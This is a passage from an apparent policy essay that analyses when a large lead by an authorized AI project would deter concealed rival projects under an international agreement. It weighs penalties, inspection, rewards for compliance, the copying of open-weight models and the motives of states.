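A large lead reduces the project's chance of finishing first. If that chance falls to 1 percent, the project stops in every row where second place is worthless. Where second place is worth 40, it stops only if the agreement also has a larger penalty, better inspection or a greater reward for complying, so the lead and these other terms are complements.

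Better inspection has the largest effect in the example because it raises the expected penalty and takes away the second prize. Doubling the penalty raises only the expected penalty. States may also be unwilling to impose a severe penalty on a powerful country, which would know this in advance.

Second place is likely to be valuable to a project that wants a particular ability rather than a commercial victory. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, more than 60 years after the United States, with no prospect of matching the American arsenal. It wanted to deter an attack, and a few bombs could help with that. Similarly, an AI system for breaking into computers or watching dissidents might be useful long after somebody else had built a better one.

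By contrast, a company that has broken an international agreement would find it difficult to advertise its product and attract customers. It could still use a secret model internally, perhaps to trade or to design other products, but it would then be competing with users of the authorized project's technology. For most companies, a forbidden project that trails the authorized one is probably worth little.

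### Penalties already earned and exits still open

If a project will face a penalty whether or not it stops, the penalty is as irrelevant to its decision to continue as money already spent, even if the same penalty would have discouraged it from starting. In the example, suppose the project has already spent its 10 and would face the same chance of discovery and the same penalty if it quit today. If second place is worthless, it now needs only about a 6 percent chance of finishing first to make continuing worthwhile, because it gives up only the 5 it could have by complying.

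An agreement could correct this by making the penalty grow with the length or scale of the violation, and by reducing it for projects that come forward. But a project that expects leniency has less reason not to start, so the reduction should probably be large for a project that reveals itself and small for one that only stops when inspectors are close.

The value of complying also matters. Inflection, Adept and 01.AI could stop competing at the frontier partly because their staff could find jobs elsewhere and the companies had other products to sell. Scientists in a forbidden project might have no comparable employer unless the agreement provided one. An authorized project could hire some of them and give complying states a share of its benefits. In the example, raising the value of complying from 5 to 20 has a larger effect than doubling the penalty, and states may accept that change more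 readily.

The open developers gave money as their main reason for quitting, but money may matter less to a government. A company that is behind must persuade investors each time it needs more chips, whereas officials can fund a secret program from a defense budget and may see it as a matter of survival. They would also have fewer outsiders to tell them it was failing.

### Announcing a lead without giving it away

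A lead can discourage a rival project only if the rival knows about it. If an authorized project kept its progress secret, a rival might believe it could still win. Demonstrating the lead would remove this hope. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model supports such openness unless the race depends very little on luck.

The demonstration may also help the laggard. A success proves that a method can work, which can attract competitors, as it did in superconductivity. A project that wants only second place has even more reason to continue once it knows its goal is achievable. The authorized project would do best to let inspectors or independent evaluators confirm what its system can do while keeping its methods secret.

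The authorized project in the lead would not know about the concealed project or how far it had progressed, so it could not speed up in response. A concealed project therefore has a better chance of overtaking the leader than an open one equally far behind, and the leader would need a larger lead to discourage it.

The concealed project can save money by copying published models. 01.AI no longer trains base models because it can adapt those that others publish, and a project outside an agreement could start from the same models. A ban on new releases would not remove copies already downloaded. If open-weight models were four months behind the leaders when an agreement took effect, the concealed project would start at most about four months behind, having spent almost nothing to get there. The gap would be larger if the leaders had unpublished advances.

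Copying most helps a project that needs only a fixed ability. It can bring a project that is behind close to the published frontier, but one that needs to finish first must eventually do something the leader has not done. In the table, halving the cost of the work lowers the chance of finishing first that such a project needs from 31 percent to only 25 percent. An agreement that restricted the publication of dangerous models and methods would therefore most hinder projects that need only a fixed ability, which are also the projects a lead discourages least. Fixes can also reveal information, as the Firefox experiment showed, so even a leader's defensive work may help those behind it.

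### Which projects a large lead would stop

A large lead should discourage a company that hopes to sell the best model, since the company would pay most of the cost and have little chance of winning. It should also discourage a state that wants AI only in order to dominate everyone else, if the state believes the lead is real and doesn't expect the authorized project to stop. Either might instead do what Inflection and Aleph Alpha did and build less ambitious systems, which an agreement might allow.

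A rival's lead should have little effect on a project that wants a fixed military, political or criminal capability. The lead can make that capability less useful, for instance if the leader repairs software flaws before others can exploit them. But in the example, the value of second place would have to fall a long way, to below about 31, before even a project with no chance of winning had reason to quit.

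States that fear the leader are the hardest to discourage, because a larger lead may make them try harder. If a government expects a rival to use the authorized project against it, losing is worse than never having raced, and quitting offers no protection. This resembles the races in which a heavy penalty for losing leads to a last stand. The government may also accept a higher risk of an accident, particularly if it thinks defeat would be nearly as bad. A lead would discourage such a state only if the agreement made losing tolerable, perhaps through shared control of the authorized project or a credible limit on its military use.

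A concealed project that continued despite being far behind would be less safe, because it could not invite outside testers or report its accidents to other laboratories, and employees who objected would have no regulator they could safely approach. If less advanced systems can also cause a catastrophe, most of the danger remains unless the leader's advantage makes the project quit.
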